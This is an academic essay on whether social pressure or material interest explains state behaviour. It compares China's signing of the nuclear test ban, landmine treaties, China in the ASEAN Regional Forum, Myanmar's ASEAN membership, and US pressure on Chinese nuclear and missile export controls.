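India is a good comparison because it faced the same audience in the same negotiations. It had called for a test ban since 1954, took part in the talks from the beginning, and had a reputation among developing countries to lose, yet it refused to sign. Many Indians associated the option of building nuclear weapons with independence and status, and their ambassador said that India would not accept a treaty without a timetable for nuclear disarmament. China was already one of the five recognized nuclear powers, and signing confirmed it as a responsible member of that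 group, whereas India would have had to accept permanent exclusion from it. Concern for their standing therefore led China to sign and India to refuse. Founders who hope to shame a laggard into better conduct need to know which role its leaders think they are defending.

### What the rival explanations can account for

Japan, a large donor to China, suspended the grants in its aid program after China's nuclear test in May 1995. In August the Japanese parliament condemned the testing, and the government froze grants for the rest of the year. Some analysts thought China called off a test that autumn to avoid losing more aid, which would mean that financial pressure stopped a test when general disapproval had not.

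The rest of the record fits the aid explanation poorly. China had promised a treaty by 1996 well before Japan suspended any aid, and it tested twice in 1996 while the grants were still frozen. Most of Japan's official funding came as low-interest loans, which Japan considered cutting after the July test but did not. After China signed, the two governments began negotiating a package of about $5.3 billion in yen loans for 1996 to 1998, and in March 1997 Japan said it would restore the grants. The loans look like a reward, and Chinese leaders may well have expected that stopping the tests would protect this funding. But this was the fourth such package, and Japan had not cut the loans over the nuclear tests, so China could reasonably have expected them to continue in some form.

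Technical help from abroad would explain how China could stop testing, but the evidence here does not show that another country gave it a substitute for testing in return for its signature. *Chinese nuclear threat is real*, a 1999 opinion article in The Japan Times, assumed that China had foreseen a technical breakthrough that would let it suspend testing. It cited press reports, including one about a visit to Beijing by William Perry, the US defense secretary. Russian scientists gave China technical arguments for peaceful explosions, but those supported a demand that China later dropped. American and Chinese laboratories began an exchange program in the mid-1990s, which Medeiros describes as a forum for discussing nonproliferation. If China had received a substitute for testing, its weapons scientists should have become less worried about the ban, yet in 1997 Sun was still describing it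 as a heavier burden for China than for the others.

A stronger rival explanation is that China had finished the tests it needed. This accounts for the faster pace of testing, the slow negotiating and the sudden flexibility of June 1996. Zou's report, *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, also says that China had by then established an effective nuclear force for self-defense. But the dates also fit the opposite explanation, that the laboratories hurried because the leaders had already set a deadline. Gill and Medeiros think that by 1993 the leaders had probably decided in principle to sign. If so, the testing program explains why China stopped in July 1996 and not a year earlier, but not why it agreed to stop at all, against the advice of the people running the program.

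Finally, China may have expected the treaty to bind others more tightly. Rebecca Johnson lists stopping India and Pakistan from developing their arsenals among the main reasons the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate. China insisted that the treaty take effect only when every country capable of testing had joined, including India, Israel and Pakistan. Britain and Russia also wanted a strict condition, and the final text requires forty-four named states to ratify. The hope of binding others explains very well why China was tough on that clause, but less well why it signed. India had announced its refusal by the summer of 1996, and China signed anyway, accepting limits that its rival had escaped.

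By the end of July 1996 China had given up both testing until the treaty took effect and seeking an exemption for peaceful explosions. Gill and Medeiros suggest that its leaders may originally have agreed to a treaty on the understanding that they could keep testing in the interim, or in the hope of the exemption. India's refusal meant that the treaty would not take effect for years, so signing would have required little of China if it had continued testing in the meantime, as other delegations feared it would.

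Social influence helps most in explaining China's later concessions. It may not have produced the original decision of 1993, about which little is known. Disapproval from other governments discouraged China from missing the deadline or exploiting the gap before the treaty took effect, and the extra tests made it easier for China to accept stopping. This claim is narrower than Johnston's, but it fits both China's signature and its refusal to stop testing sooner.

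### Landmines in two forums

China also accepted new limits on landmines in 1996. That year, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty, revised its protocol restricting the use of mines and booby traps. The revision set manufacturing standards that would make antipersonnel mines less dangerous to civilians. China's army sold mines and stood to lose money from the change. Johnston again credits diplomats who were looking for a compromise that would protect China's image.

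A year later, a different group of states completed a treaty in Ottawa that banned antipersonnel mines altogether. China refused to join, although the Ottawa campaign attracted far more public attention than the protocol had. If disapproval alone could change China's policy, the Ottawa campaign should have had at least as much effect.

China accepted the landmine protocol but not the Ottawa treaty partly because the protocol demanded less. It let China keep its mines if it made them to a new standard, while the Ottawa treaty would have taken them away. A government that cared only about its army would have made the same choices, so we can't tell from these two cases whether China was acting on reputation or material interest. The test ban is of some help because it demanded a lot of China, and China still agreed to it, through a forum whose authority it accepted.

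The forum also seems to have mattered. Governments negotiated the landmine protocol by consensus, and China had a seat. The Ottawa process, which China refused to join, deliberately bypassed that system, and campaign groups took its demands to the public. Ambrosetti thinks Ottawa exposed the weakness of negotiating outside the intergovernmental model that most states accept. China could more easily dismiss criticism from such a campaign. It was also less isolated than in the last months of the test ban talks, when it was the only country still testing, because the United States, Russia and India stayed out of Ottawa too.

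Johnston's second example of pressure that largely failed is the international appeals over human rights in China. China appears to have responded when it saw its critics as a legitimate audience and would otherwise have been nearly alone. Moral pressure by itself appears to have achieved little.

Consensus gives a reluctant state a reason to stay and bargain, because it can block a text it dislikes or get the text changed, as China did on inspections. If it blocks, though, everyone can see who is blocking. Rebecca Johnson writes that by 1996 China was choosing to commit itself to a treaty it had helped to negotiate. By contrast, China never signed the partial test ban that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated among themselves in 1963. The two periods differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but China's seat may have mattered because it gave China a say over the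 terms, a benefit of membership that requires no socialization.

It also has a drawback for the other members, because a treaty that every reluctant state can accept may require little. The political scientist Giovanni Mantilla argues that states sometimes create weak treaties to relieve social pressure, and he calls these treaties face-saving institutions. His main case is the 1980 convention, and he traced its origins using Red Cross records and government archives in Britain, the United States, France and Mexico.

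In the early 1970s Sweden, Mexico and their allies won large majorities in the General Assembly for restricting weapons such as napalm and landmines. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not want the restrictions, but they also did not want to be seen obstructing a humanitarian cause, so they stayed in the talks and steered them. Western governments disputed the medical evidence, pressed for decisions by consensus, and helped move the detailed discussion into meetings of experts in Lucerne and Lugano. Only about thirty poorer countries attended these meetings, and few of them had delegates who could argue the technical points. In 1977 a British negotiator wrote that the ideal course was to be "thoroughly hypocritical", appearing to help while making sure the work made no real progress.

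The treaty they eventually accepted had no inspections or means of enforcement. It completely banned only weapons designed to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and reportedly no country had any. But it did restrict the use of mines and incendiary weapons against civilians, so Mantilla regards it as a compromise rather than an empty gesture. It also created review conferences, which members used to tighten the mines protocol in 1996. Frustration with members' habit of deciding by consensus then helped bring about the Ottawa ban.

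Mantilla's evidence supports Johnston on one point. If the two superpowers spent ten years avoiding embarrassment in front of much weaker states, China may have done the same. The private papers are also better evidence of motive than interviews given years later, and no comparable Chinese records are open for the talks of the 1990s. But Mantilla's case also shows that a state under social pressure may work to weaken a rule before accepting it, as China may have done with the mines protocol. The test ban was stricter, since it prohibited every nuclear explosion, but a condition that China, Russia and Britain insisted on has kept it from taking full legal effect.

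### Is reputation a form of power?

Ambrosetti objects that Johnston separates concern for reputation from the pursuit of material power. Johnston treats sensitivity to criticism largely as mental discomfort felt by officials who identify with their state. Ambrosetti thinks that standing also affects what material resources leaders can mobilize. On this view, a government that protects its reputation is protecting its power, and China signed out of ordinary self-interest.

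He adds that powerful states probably help to create the collective disapproval that Johnston treats as social. The test ban offers some support for this. Writing in China Daily (2014), one of China's negotiators recalled that the United States had forced Britain to stop testing, supported worldwide demonstrations against French tests and put great pressure on China. The negotiator was trying to embarrass the United States for not ratifying the treaty, and probably overstated its control of the protests. But the American moratorium of 1992 did end British testing. China became more isolated as each nuclear power stopped testing, partly because of American policy.

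Johnston tries to rule out the possibility that China was only courting the United States. He points out that China fired missiles toward Taiwan while the test ban talks were under way, which was unlikely to win American goodwill. Ambrosetti replies that other parts of the army or government may have pushed for the firings, or that Beijing may have meant them for a domestic audience. In either case, the diplomats in Geneva could still have been trying to please Washington. Johnston's own account describes a government divided over the test ban, so it is hard for him to argue that Beijing was united on Taiwan.

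Johnston's defenders can best reply by admitting that a good reputation often brings material benefits, then asking what China's officials expected to gain in this case. If any possible future advantage counts as material interest, no decision could be evidence against the theory that states act out of material interest, so the test should be limited to concrete advantages, which can be checked. Japan's loans were probably one, and better relations with Washington may have been another. Neither explains why Chinese officials worried about developing countries, which had little money or technology to offer. But those countries had United Nations votes that were useful to China, so even this test does not fully separate concern for reputation from material interest.

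Other governments' expectations shaped China's choice, whether its leaders valued approval for its own sake or for the advantages that came with it. China could have sought prestige by building better warheads, as its laboratories wanted. But in 1996 its diplomats argued that a responsible great power would sign the test ban treaty, and that argument depended on what other governments expected of such a power.

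China's decision in 1996 doesn't show whether it gave way mainly because powerful states stood behind the criticism or because it valued approval in itself, since the United States and most developing countries were asking for the same thing. The difference matters to the founders of a new body. If the backing of powerful states mattered most, the pressure would weaken when those states lost interest, or when one of them was the laggard. If approval mattered in itself, a large group of weaker members could keep up the pressure on its own.

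## China in the ASEAN Regional Forum and Myanmar in ASEAN

Southeast Asia's security talks are a different case of social pressure from the test ban, because weaker states lead them. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) began in 1967 with five members. It decides by consensus, and its central rule is that members do not interfere in one another's domestic affairs. In 1994 it launched the ASEAN Regional Forum, where its members discuss security with outside powers, including China, Japan and the United States.

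The ASEAN Regional Forum and ASEAN both set a low bar for entry. China was a founding member of the forum while it still distrusted multilateral security talks, and it came to support them within a few years. Myanmar joined ASEAN in 1997 under a military government that jailed its opponents and continued to do so after joining.

### A forum with few obligations

Acharya lists the forum's working rules as consensus, voluntary compliance and leadership by ASEAN. The forum's guiding idea was cooperative security, which means reassuring possible enemies instead of forming alliances against them. The forum started with confidence-building measures, such as visits between armed forces and statements of defense policy. Some members hoped to go on to preventive diplomacy, in which the forum would act to keep a dispute from turning violent.

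The forum met several of Checkel's conditions for persuasion. Members could talk away from public pressure, and Acharya thinks ASEAN had the standing to make others listen. ASEAN was the region's oldest surviving political grouping, its members had kept the peace among themselves, and it had played a part in the Cambodian peace process. But the foreign ministers met only once a year, and closer contact took place in working groups between those meetings and in unofficial "track two" talks.

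Beijing was at first suspicious of the forum, according to Ge's 2004 thesis, *China's Evolving Regional Security Strategy*. Chinese officials tended to see multilateral security schemes in Asia as attempts to encircle a rising China. At a meeting of senior officials from the forum's members in Bangkok in May 1994, Australia, with Canada's support, proposed working groups on confidence-building measures. China resisted this and every other concrete step.

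China's position had softened by August 1995, when the forum held its second annual meeting in Brunei. Qian Qichen, China's foreign minister, said his government and the ASEAN states had agreed on how the forum should proceed. China endorsed the forum for the first time and accepted a chairman's statement that mentioned concern about competing territorial claims. In March 1997, China and the Philippines co-chaired a working group on confidence-building in Beijing. Two years earlier, the Philippines had discovered Chinese structures on Mischief Reef, a part of the South China Sea that both countries claim.

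Qian's remark doesn't show whether China warmed to the forum or the forum settled on a pace that China could accept. China was a founding member and the forum works by consensus, so China could block proposals from the start. Some of the early convergence may therefore have come from the forum adapting to China.

### The case that China was persuaded

Johnston treats the forum as his main example of persuasion. He argues that its character convinced Chinese officials that the region's states could escape a contest in which each looks after itself. He relies on interviews, official statements and media coverage. Acharya also points to Johnston's evidence that China changed how its bureaucracy made decisions in ways that supported multilateral diplomacy.

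The best-known change in official language was the "new security concept", which Chinese leaders began to promote around 1997. They said countries should seek security through dialogue, mutual trust and economic cooperation. Chinese officials were now recommending multilateral talks, which they had regarded as a possible trap a few years earlier.

China also began to take the initiative. It supported the admission of India, a rival with which it had fought a war, and regularly took part in confidence-building measures. In 2004 it proposed a conference of senior defense officials within the forum. If China had wanted only to keep the forum harmless, it could have attended, said little and blocked what it disliked.

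These initiatives show that Chinese officials had found a use for the forum, but they are weaker evidence that the officials' goals had changed. Ge, describing much the same activity, concludes that China had gradually learned to use multilateral bodies for its national interests, which is adaptation. Ge also thinks that realism, which explains what states do mainly by power and rivalry, doesn't easily explain how active China became, and wants to modify the theory rather than abandon it.

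The official language has a similar weakness as evidence, since diplomats have good reason to adopt their hosts' vocabulary whatever they believe. Ambrosetti argues that Johnston's attempt to separate real persuasion from national self-interest is even less convincing here than in his other cases, especially where it depends on speeches and media coverage. He cites the political scientists Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson on how hard it is to show that anyone has been persuaded.

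Johnston's interviews are better evidence for this case than for China's early years in the Conference on Disarmament. He conducted them while the forum was developing, so officials were describing recent events and current opinions. But they were speaking to a foreign scholar about a policy their government was promoting. Internal ministry papers recording the same reasons would be more convincing, but they are closed.

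### Two white papers

The forum's influence is easier to trace in China's defense white papers, its public statements of military policy. Several members, including Australia, Japan, Singapore and the United States, had published such papers for years. Thailand and Malaysia issued reports in 1994, and Indonesia followed in 1995. At the Brunei meeting, ministers called on all members to submit voluntary annual statements of defense policy. About three months later, China published a 34-page paper on arms control and disarmament.

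Gill and Medeiros think pressure from abroad, especially in the forum, was probably a significant reason for the white paper. But William Perry, the US defense secretary, had also been urging the Chinese military to be more open since his visit in November 1994, and the paper came out just as one of his senior officials, Joseph Nye, arrived in China. Since the forum and the Pentagon both wanted the paper at the time, we can't tell from the date alone which mattered more.

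The evidence is better for the second paper, which covered national defense as a whole and appeared in July 1998. A Foreign Ministry official told Gill and Medeiros that China's participation in the forum had directly prompted it. The drafters planned their work so that the paper would be ready for the forum's meeting in Manila that month. Current and former officers also said that foreign governments had received the first paper more warmly than many Chinese officials expected, and that diplomats then began asking for a fuller one.

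China's white papers look like a result of social influence, perhaps with some mimicking. China published one after other members had published theirs, and published another after foreign governments approved of the first. Army officers from the General Staff and the Academy of Military Sciences led a drafting team of six or seven people, prepared the outline and coordinated the meetings. Gill and Medeiros suggest that military circles may have been coming to accept openness as a way to improve security, and that the promotion of younger officers helped get the paper finished.

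Most of the contents of both papers had already appeared in official statements or other public sources. China's armed forces had long treated secrecy as a form of deterrence, because an enemy who doesn't know about a weakness can't plan to exploit it. Sha Zukang, the disarmament ambassador, said in 1996, a year after the first paper, that absolute military transparency was impossible. Johnston looks for cases in which a state accepts real limits on its power, and publishing facts that are already known does not limit a state's power.

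The forum also encouraged members to report their arms imports and exports to a United Nations register. China had reported every year since the register began several years earlier, but it submitted nothing in 1998 and 1999. It was protesting because the United States had listed its military exports to Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory.

### The realist alternative

Michael Leifer, a scholar of Southeast Asia, thought the forum had what he called a structural flaw, because a group of weak states was trying to manage the balance of power in a region that contained nearly all the great powers. He believed the forum could only supplement that balance, and could succeed only if the balance was already reasonably even. Acharya summarizes this view and disputes it.

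On this reading, China took part because the forum helped it compete. The United States has formal alliances with Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines and Thailand, while China has very few allies, so a forum based on the idea that security should not depend on alliances suited China. Acharya, who believes that socialization took place, accepts that China also had strategic aims, which were to calm fears about its rise and to use ASEAN's support to discourage Washington from trying to contain it. Gill, writing without Medeiros for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, says that by 1997 Beijing had come to see that the forum could help it balance its neighbors.

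The timing fits the realist explanation. In April 1996, weeks after China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, the United States and Japan reaffirmed their alliance and broadened its purpose. China began promoting the new security concept the following year, and its 1998 white paper criticized military alliances as a basis for security. China may have used this language because it sincerely believed in dialogue or because it wanted to argue against American bases. Ambrosetti concludes that Johnston struggles to rule out the possibility that China was responding to American pressure.

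China's later diplomacy offers the realists more support. The Asan Forum's *What to Make of Xi Jinping’s Vision for Asian Security?* describes President Xi's plan to strengthen a different organization, the Conference on Interaction and Confidence-Building Measures in Asia, which has twenty-six members but includes the United States, Japan and the Philippines only as observers. Asialink's *Building peace in Asia* notes that China has recently contrasted a harmonious "Asian way" with American alliances while building up forces in the South China Sea. Goh (2014) suggests that the region's governments may support ASEAN's bodies for more instrumental reasons than many people expected.

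All of this happened long after the white papers, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese officials believed in the 1990s. Diplomats could have been persuaded then and lost the argument later. Still, these later events make it harder to treat Chinese enthusiasm for multilateral talks as a sign of restraint, because a state can value a forum for the advantage it offers over a rival.

### What could separate the two explanations

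Both explanations predict that China would attend, praise dialogue and volunteer to host meetings. They differ over measures that would restrict China without weakening the United States. Chinese officials would likely have supported some of these if they had come to believe in cooperative security, and resisted them if they saw the forum as a counterweight to American alliances.

China mostly resisted. According to Acharya, it accepted confidence-building measures limited to declarations, but argued for narrow definitions that would keep out intrusive or binding ones. It did not want the forum to take on conflict resolution or a full role in preventive diplomacy. It opposed discussing the South China Sea in the forum and excluded the subject of Taiwan.

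The best evidence on the other side comes from outside the forum's meetings. In 1995 China agreed to discuss the South China Sea with the ASEAN states as a group. It had previously insisted on dealing with each claimant separately, which gave it a large advantage over countries such as the Philippines. Giving up some of that advantage was a real concession. A realist could reply that the concession was worth making to keep Southeast Asia from moving closer to Washington after the discovery at Mischief Reef, and nothing in the public record rules this out.

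Two further kinds of evidence would help show whether the forum persuaded Chinese officials. The first would compare officials who attended with colleagues of similar rank who did not. If the forum persuaded those who attended, they should have argued for more openness in internal meetings, even on subjects that gave China no advantage over the United States. The second is China's conduct in bodies without American members, where a persuaded government should accept similar limits on itself, while one concerned mainly with American alliances would have less reason to.

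Acharya classifies China's conduct in the forum as Type III, his category for behavior that mixes calculation and norms. The classification is plausible, though he acknowledges that he belongs to the school that emphasizes norms. It is also hard to refute, because almost any mix of cooperation and self-interest would fit. The evidence that China learned to use the forum is clearer than the evidence that the forum changed what China wanted.

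The forum's members have often avoided confrontation, which may have limited its influence, because a body can exert little social influence if nobody in it expresses disapproval. In the test ban talks, by contrast, many governments openly criticized China. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reported that when the forum met in 2014, no country directly challenged China over its recent conflicts in the South China Sea. A study from the Carnegie Endowment (2011) attributes the continuing preference for autonomy among participants in Asia's regional bodies to a lack of trust between them.

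### Myanmar's admission

Myanmar hosted that 2014 meeting as ASEAN's chair that year, seventeen years after its disputed admission. Its army had seized power in 1962. The army allowed an election in 1990 but refused to hand over power after Aung San Suu Kyi's party won by a wide margin. Western governments tried to isolate the generals, while ASEAN favored "constructive engagement".

Kelley (2010), in *The Role of Membership Rules in Regional Organizations*, describes three positions in the debate over admitting Myanmar to ASEAN. Some members wanted Myanmar to change its domestic policies first. Others said its internal politics were none of ASEAN's business. A third group argued that membership could improve the political situation in Myanmar, which is the argument for admitting a laggard early. Several governments also hoped to reduce Myanmar's dependence on China, so they had a reason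 to admit it even if they doubted it would reform.

ASEAN delayed giving Myanmar observer status but admitted it as a full member in July 1997. That same month it postponed the admission of Cambodia, where one of two prime ministers had just overthrown the other by force. Singapore's foreign minister argued that admitting Cambodia then would imply that ASEAN condoned unconstitutional changes of government. The official explanation was that the coup was not a purely domestic matter because it had violated an international peace agreement. ASEAN could therefore make a candidate wait, but chose not to do so over repression in Myanmar.

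Before joining ASEAN, Myanmar had made some minor concessions on the return of Muslim refugees. Kelley finds that it made no more afterward. She writes that the government took admission as a sign of legitimacy and stepped up its oppression of the opposition. If she is right, early entry made things worse, because it gave the generals approval without requiring them to change anything.

Kelley's claim that Myanmar's government did not relax its control after joining ASEAN is well established. Her explanation, that membership made the generals bolder, is an inference, since she quotes none of them saying so. The army had faced student protests in late 1996 and might have tightened its control anyway. But the ASEAN members who expected engagement to help had predicted an improvement, and there was little sign of one for more than a decade.

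### From the charter to the coup

In November 2007, two months after Myanmar's army violently suppressed protests led by Buddhist monks, ASEAN's leaders signed a charter that promised a human rights body. Several countries threatened not to ratify it until Myanmar's record improved. Kelley reports that all of them ratified within a year, although Myanmar had made no progress. The human rights body has no real power and must respect the rule of non-interference.

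The threat was weak partly because carrying it out would have delayed the charter, which the countries making the threat wanted for other reasons, including closer economic integration. ASEAN's consensus rule also gave Myanmar a say in any collective decision about its own conduct. The main European security organization had dealt with this problem in 1992 by allowing members to act without the consent of a state that had grossly violated its commitments.

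Kelley and Acharya both published their studies before Myanmar had gone far in opening its politics. In 2011 the generals handed over to a nominally civilian government, and in 2016 Aung San Suu Kyi's party took office after winning an election. The army had opened the political system on terms that protected its own position, under a constitution it had written to give itself a quarter of the seats in parliament and control of the security ministries. Engagement may simply have needed more time to work, but Western sanctions and Myanmar's dependence on China could also explain the timing.

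On February 1, 2021, after Aung San Suu Kyi's party had won another election, the army arrested her and took back full power. In April, ASEAN's leaders met the head of the junta, Min Aung Hlaing, in Jakarta. They announced a five-point plan that called for an end to violence, talks among all parties, a special envoy, a visit by the envoy to Myanmar, and humanitarian aid. The army went on attacking its opponents. In October 2021, ASEAN excluded Min Aung Hlaing from its summit and offered Myanmar's seat to a nonpolitical representative.

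Exclusion from summits did not restore the elected government. After the authorities dissolved Aung San Suu Kyi's party, the army held staged elections in December 2025 and January 2026, and the party it supports won. The other members had already given Myanmar's 2026 turn as ASEAN chair to the Philippines, an unusually strong step for a group committed to non-interference. Almost three decades after Myanmar joined, the clearest change in conduct was among the older members, who had become willing to penalize a government for how it took power.

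### Why the results differed

Acharya attributes the failure in Myanmar partly to a lack of contact. The regime had long been isolated, and ASEAN's policy of engagement in the 1990s did not include direct talks with it. This may explain the years before admission, but it is less convincing for the years after, when Myanmar's ministers and officials regularly attended ASEAN meetings. It matters more whether the people who attended also decided how to treat the opposition. Delegation lists could show how often senior army officers took part and whether the same people returned. In China's case, army staff helped write the white paper that the forum had requested.

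The two governments also faced different demands. The forum asked China for a document, and China could decide what to put in it. Myanmar's critics wanted the army to tolerate opponents who had already beaten it in an election. ASEAN did not make this a condition of membership, and it had little standing to do so, because its members in 1997 included communist Vietnam, the sultanate of Brunei and Indonesia under President Suharto, a former general.

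It is hard to call Myanmar a failure of socialization, because ASEAN's strongest norm was non-interference, which the generals were happy to accept. Acharya points out that ASEAN attracted new members by offering them protection from interference. Contact with a group can be expected to spread the norms the group actually follows, and most of ASEAN's members were not practicing democracy. Although Myanmar was a laggard by the standard of its democratic critics, it was a fairly ordinary member by ASEAN's own rules in 1997.

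The diplomats' influence at home probably also differed. Chinese diplomats who wanted a second white paper had the support of a specialized department, and their leaders wanted calmer relations with neighboring countries. A Myanmar diplomat who came back from an ASEAN meeting in favor of political reform would have had to persuade the officers who stood to lose power. If Myanmar's foreign ministry had overruled the army on a domestic matter, that would be evidence against this explanation.

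Finally, reform threatened the survival of Myanmar's regime, whereas nothing the forum asked for endangered Communist Party rule in China. The army's conduct between 2011 and 2021 fits this explanation well. It shared power while the constitution protected it, then took power back after its opponents won two elections in a row.

All four conditions favored change in China and worked against it in Myanmar, so comparing the two countries cannot show which condition mattered most. Comparing different issues within one country is more useful. From 1994 on, China's diplomats met the same governments in the forum whatever the subject, yet China changed its position on white papers and refused even to discuss Taiwan. The difference lay in what China's leaders thought they could safely concede.

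## How far US pressure explains China's controls on nuclear and missile exports

Export controls allow another comparison within China. China joined two nuclear institutions, the IAEA in 1984 and the NPT in 1992, but stayed outside the main missile one, the Missile Technology Control Regime. Members of that group have tried since 1987 to restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers or more. The United States used rewards and sanctions to bargain with China over both kinds of export. If China had restrained its missile sales as much as its nuclear sales, membership could hardly explain the restraint.

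China went much further in controlling nuclear exports than missile exports. This difference is weaker evidence for the effect of membership than it seems, because most of the nuclear changes came when Washington was offering or threatening something, and some came years after China had joined.

### How Medeiros graded American influence

The fullest study of this bargaining is the doctoral thesis by Medeiros, which covers 1980 to 2001. He drew on more than forty interviews with Chinese officials and scholars and more than thirty on the American side, many of them with people who had taken part in the talks. He also read the newspapers of China's nuclear and aerospace industries and some Chinese writings meant only for internal circulation. He sorted China's changes by how much they owed to American policy:

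- Major influence, where the change would probably not have happened otherwise: all of China's missile pledges, and its promises to stop selling Iran nuclear technology and certain cruise missiles.
- Supporting influence, where American policy sped up or deepened a change already under way: joining the IAEA and the Zangger Committee, issuing nuclear export laws, and limiting nuclear trade with Algeria and Pakistan.
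- No influence: joining the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and issuing the export rules that went with the chemical treaty.

Other governments put much less pressure on China. Britain and France followed the American lead in the 1980s by tying nuclear trade to IAEA membership. Japan suspended aid grants over China's nuclear tests but never imposed sanctions over China's exports. Israel may have helped stop a Chinese missile sale to Syria.

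The grades are rough because the records showing the size of each reward or threat are classified and, as Medeiros acknowledges, several causes often worked together. He writes that there is little evidence China would have interpreted its NPT duties strictly without American intervention. That suggests major influence, yet he grades most of those cases as supporting. He also chose nuclear and missile exports partly because American policy had concentrated on them. He left out a case study of chemical weapons, where China moved with less prompting, because he lacked space and good data. This selection may overstate the importance of American pressure to China's policy as a whole.

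Medeiros's most important finding for the question of membership is that Chinese officials came to see many of their promises as political commitments that depended on good relations with Washington. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China suspended nearly all its nonproliferation talks with the United States until July 2000, he notes in a 2001 article. A government that believed a norm was right would have little reason to make its commitment depend on an unrelated dispute.

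Shirley Kan, a specialist at the US Congressional Research Service, compiled a long record of pledges and penalties in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2015). The table combines her dates with those in the thesis and in Gill and Medeiros.

| Date | What China did | Reward or penalty | Was China in the relevant body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1985 | Promised IAEA safeguards on nuclear exports | Reward: access to US reactor technology | Joining the IAEA |
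| March 1988 | Promised to stop selling Silkworm cruise missiles to Iran | Penalty: a freeze on easing technology controls | No |
| 1991–1992 | Promised to follow the missile regime's guidelines | Penalty: sanctions, then waived | No |
| March 1992 | Joined the NPT | Neither | Joining |
| Autumn 1992 | Dropped a small reactor sale to Iran | Threat to its US trade terms | Yes |
| October 1994 | Repeated and clarified its missile promise | Penalty: sanctions, then waived | No |
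| 1995–1997 | Issued chemical export rules and ratified the chemical treaty | Neither | Joining |
| May 1996 | Promised no help to nuclear sites without safeguards | Threat of sanctions | Yes |
| September–October 1997 | Issued nuclear export rules and promised Iran no new nuclear help | Reward: a summit and a nuclear trade agreement | Yes |
| September 1997 | Promised to stop selling two types of cruise missile to Iran | Reward: the same summit | No |
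| November 2000 | Promised not to help others build nuclear-capable missiles | Both: a waiver of sanctions and progress on satellite licenses | No |
| August 2002 | Published missile export rules | Both: sanctions in 2001 and a coming summit | No |

The two changes that followed neither rewards nor penalties were decisions to join treaties. Medeiros attributes the decision to join the NPT to the easing of the Soviet-American arms race and to growing support for the treaty among developing countries, whose opinion also mattered in the test ban talks. China had supported a ban on chemical weapons for decades, and its leaders remembered Japan's use of them against Chinese troops. China's views had moved toward each treaty before it joined, which is how a selection effect arises.

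### Nuclear exports by a member

China's nuclear sales in the early 1980s were mainly a way to earn money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), a US intelligence estimate traced them to a late 1979 order for ministries to sell their surpluses abroad. Chinese firms supplied Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and even China's rival India without IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material stays in civilian use. Pakistan was a different case. Medeiros concludes from declassified intelligence and other reports that China probably gave it a basic bomb design and some highly enriched uranium.

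China also wanted American reactors, which required a nuclear cooperation agreement between the two governments. Washington broke off talks on the agreement in 1982 because China would not put its exports under safeguards, and the talks resumed in July 1983. That October, when the IAEA voted to admit China, Chinese officials promised the safeguards they had refused a year earlier. China's membership did not begin until January 1984, so contact with other members cannot have produced the promise. The IAEA may have given China a respectable way to make that promise, but the United States had also made clear that it expected China to join before nuclear trade could begin.

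China joined the IAEA in 1984, but membership did not determine how it would behave. Reports emerged that year that Chinese scientists had recently visited Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. Congress approved the cooperation agreement the next year but attached conditions that kept it from taking effect. In 1991, American satellites spotted a research reactor that China was building in the Algerian desert without safeguards. Beijing replied that it had signed the deal in February 1983, before it was a member. After repeated American protests, Algeria agreed to inspections.

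The Algerian case was less sinister than it looked. Chinese officials had given the American ambassador for nonproliferation a copy of the contract in 1988, but his office failed to pass it on. Still, China had followed the literal terms of its commitment and left a reactor uninspected until another government objected.

China's NPT membership also did not prevent a Chinese firm from selling 5,000 ring magnets to Pakistan's Kahuta facility in the mid-1990s. The magnets were custom-made for machines that enrich uranium. Chinese Foreign Ministry officials said privately that they had not known about the sale. The United States threatened sanctions, and on May 11, 1996, China promised not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked safeguards. The Clinton administration said China kept this promise, but Kan cites a 2003 report in which US intelligence could not rule out continued contacts with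 Pakistan's weapons program.

Iran is the best test of what membership contributed, because the United States was asking China for more than the treaty required. Iran belonged to the NPT, its declared facilities were under safeguards, and inspectors had found no violation. The NPT protects peaceful nuclear trade, so China could cite the treaty to defend its sales. Its foreign minister, Qian Qichen, did so in April 1995, when he told the Americans that no international law or agreement prohibited such cooperation. A Chinese diplomat who believed in the NPT could have kept defending reactor sales to Iran.

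China gave up its nuclear sales to Iran in stages. It dropped a small research reactor in 1992, around the time of a close vote in Congress on whether to attach conditions to China's normal trade terms. In September 1995, after the United States had shared intelligence on Iran's attempts to buy nuclear material, China suspended the sale of two larger reactors. At the summit between Presidents Clinton and Jiang in October 1997, it promised in writing to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and canceled a plant that would have produced material for enrichment. Clinton then took the steps needed to bring the 1985 US-China nuclear cooperation agreement into force.

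Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that by then their leaders wanted the agreement mainly to improve relations with Washington. They said the nuclear industry had not pushed hard for the agreement because it could buy reactors from Russia, France and Canada instead of the United States. A Foreign Ministry official also implied that China had kept the option of resuming nuclear sales to Iran. These statements are more consistent with a bargain than with a change in China's beliefs.

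### Missile exports by an outsider

Disputes over missiles followed much the same sequence each time. Washington imposed sanctions, China made a promise, Washington lifted the sanctions, and the two governments then disagreed about what China had promised. In June 1991, the United States sanctioned two Chinese state companies for sending missile technology to Pakistan. It waived the sanctions in March 1992, after China promised to follow the missile regime's guidelines. According to Kan, China delivered thirty-four M-11 missiles to Pakistan that November, which led to new sanctions in 1993 that Washington waived in 1994.

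The delivery came two months after President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan. Kan thinks China had probably already planned the delivery, but Chinese officials did link such exports to US arms sales to Taiwan. In 1998 China reportedly offered to stop missile sales to Iran if the United States would promise not to sell missile defenses to Taiwan. The two sides reached no agreement.

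American pressure changed what China sold. Gill and Medeiros think it probably prevented exports of complete M-9 and M-11 missiles to Iran. But Chinese firms went on selling parts, machine tools and advice. China had accepted the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime but not its annex, which lists the components they cover. It also argued that much of its help concerned a missile with a range of only 180 kilometers. Experience with that missile could still help Iran build longer-range ones.

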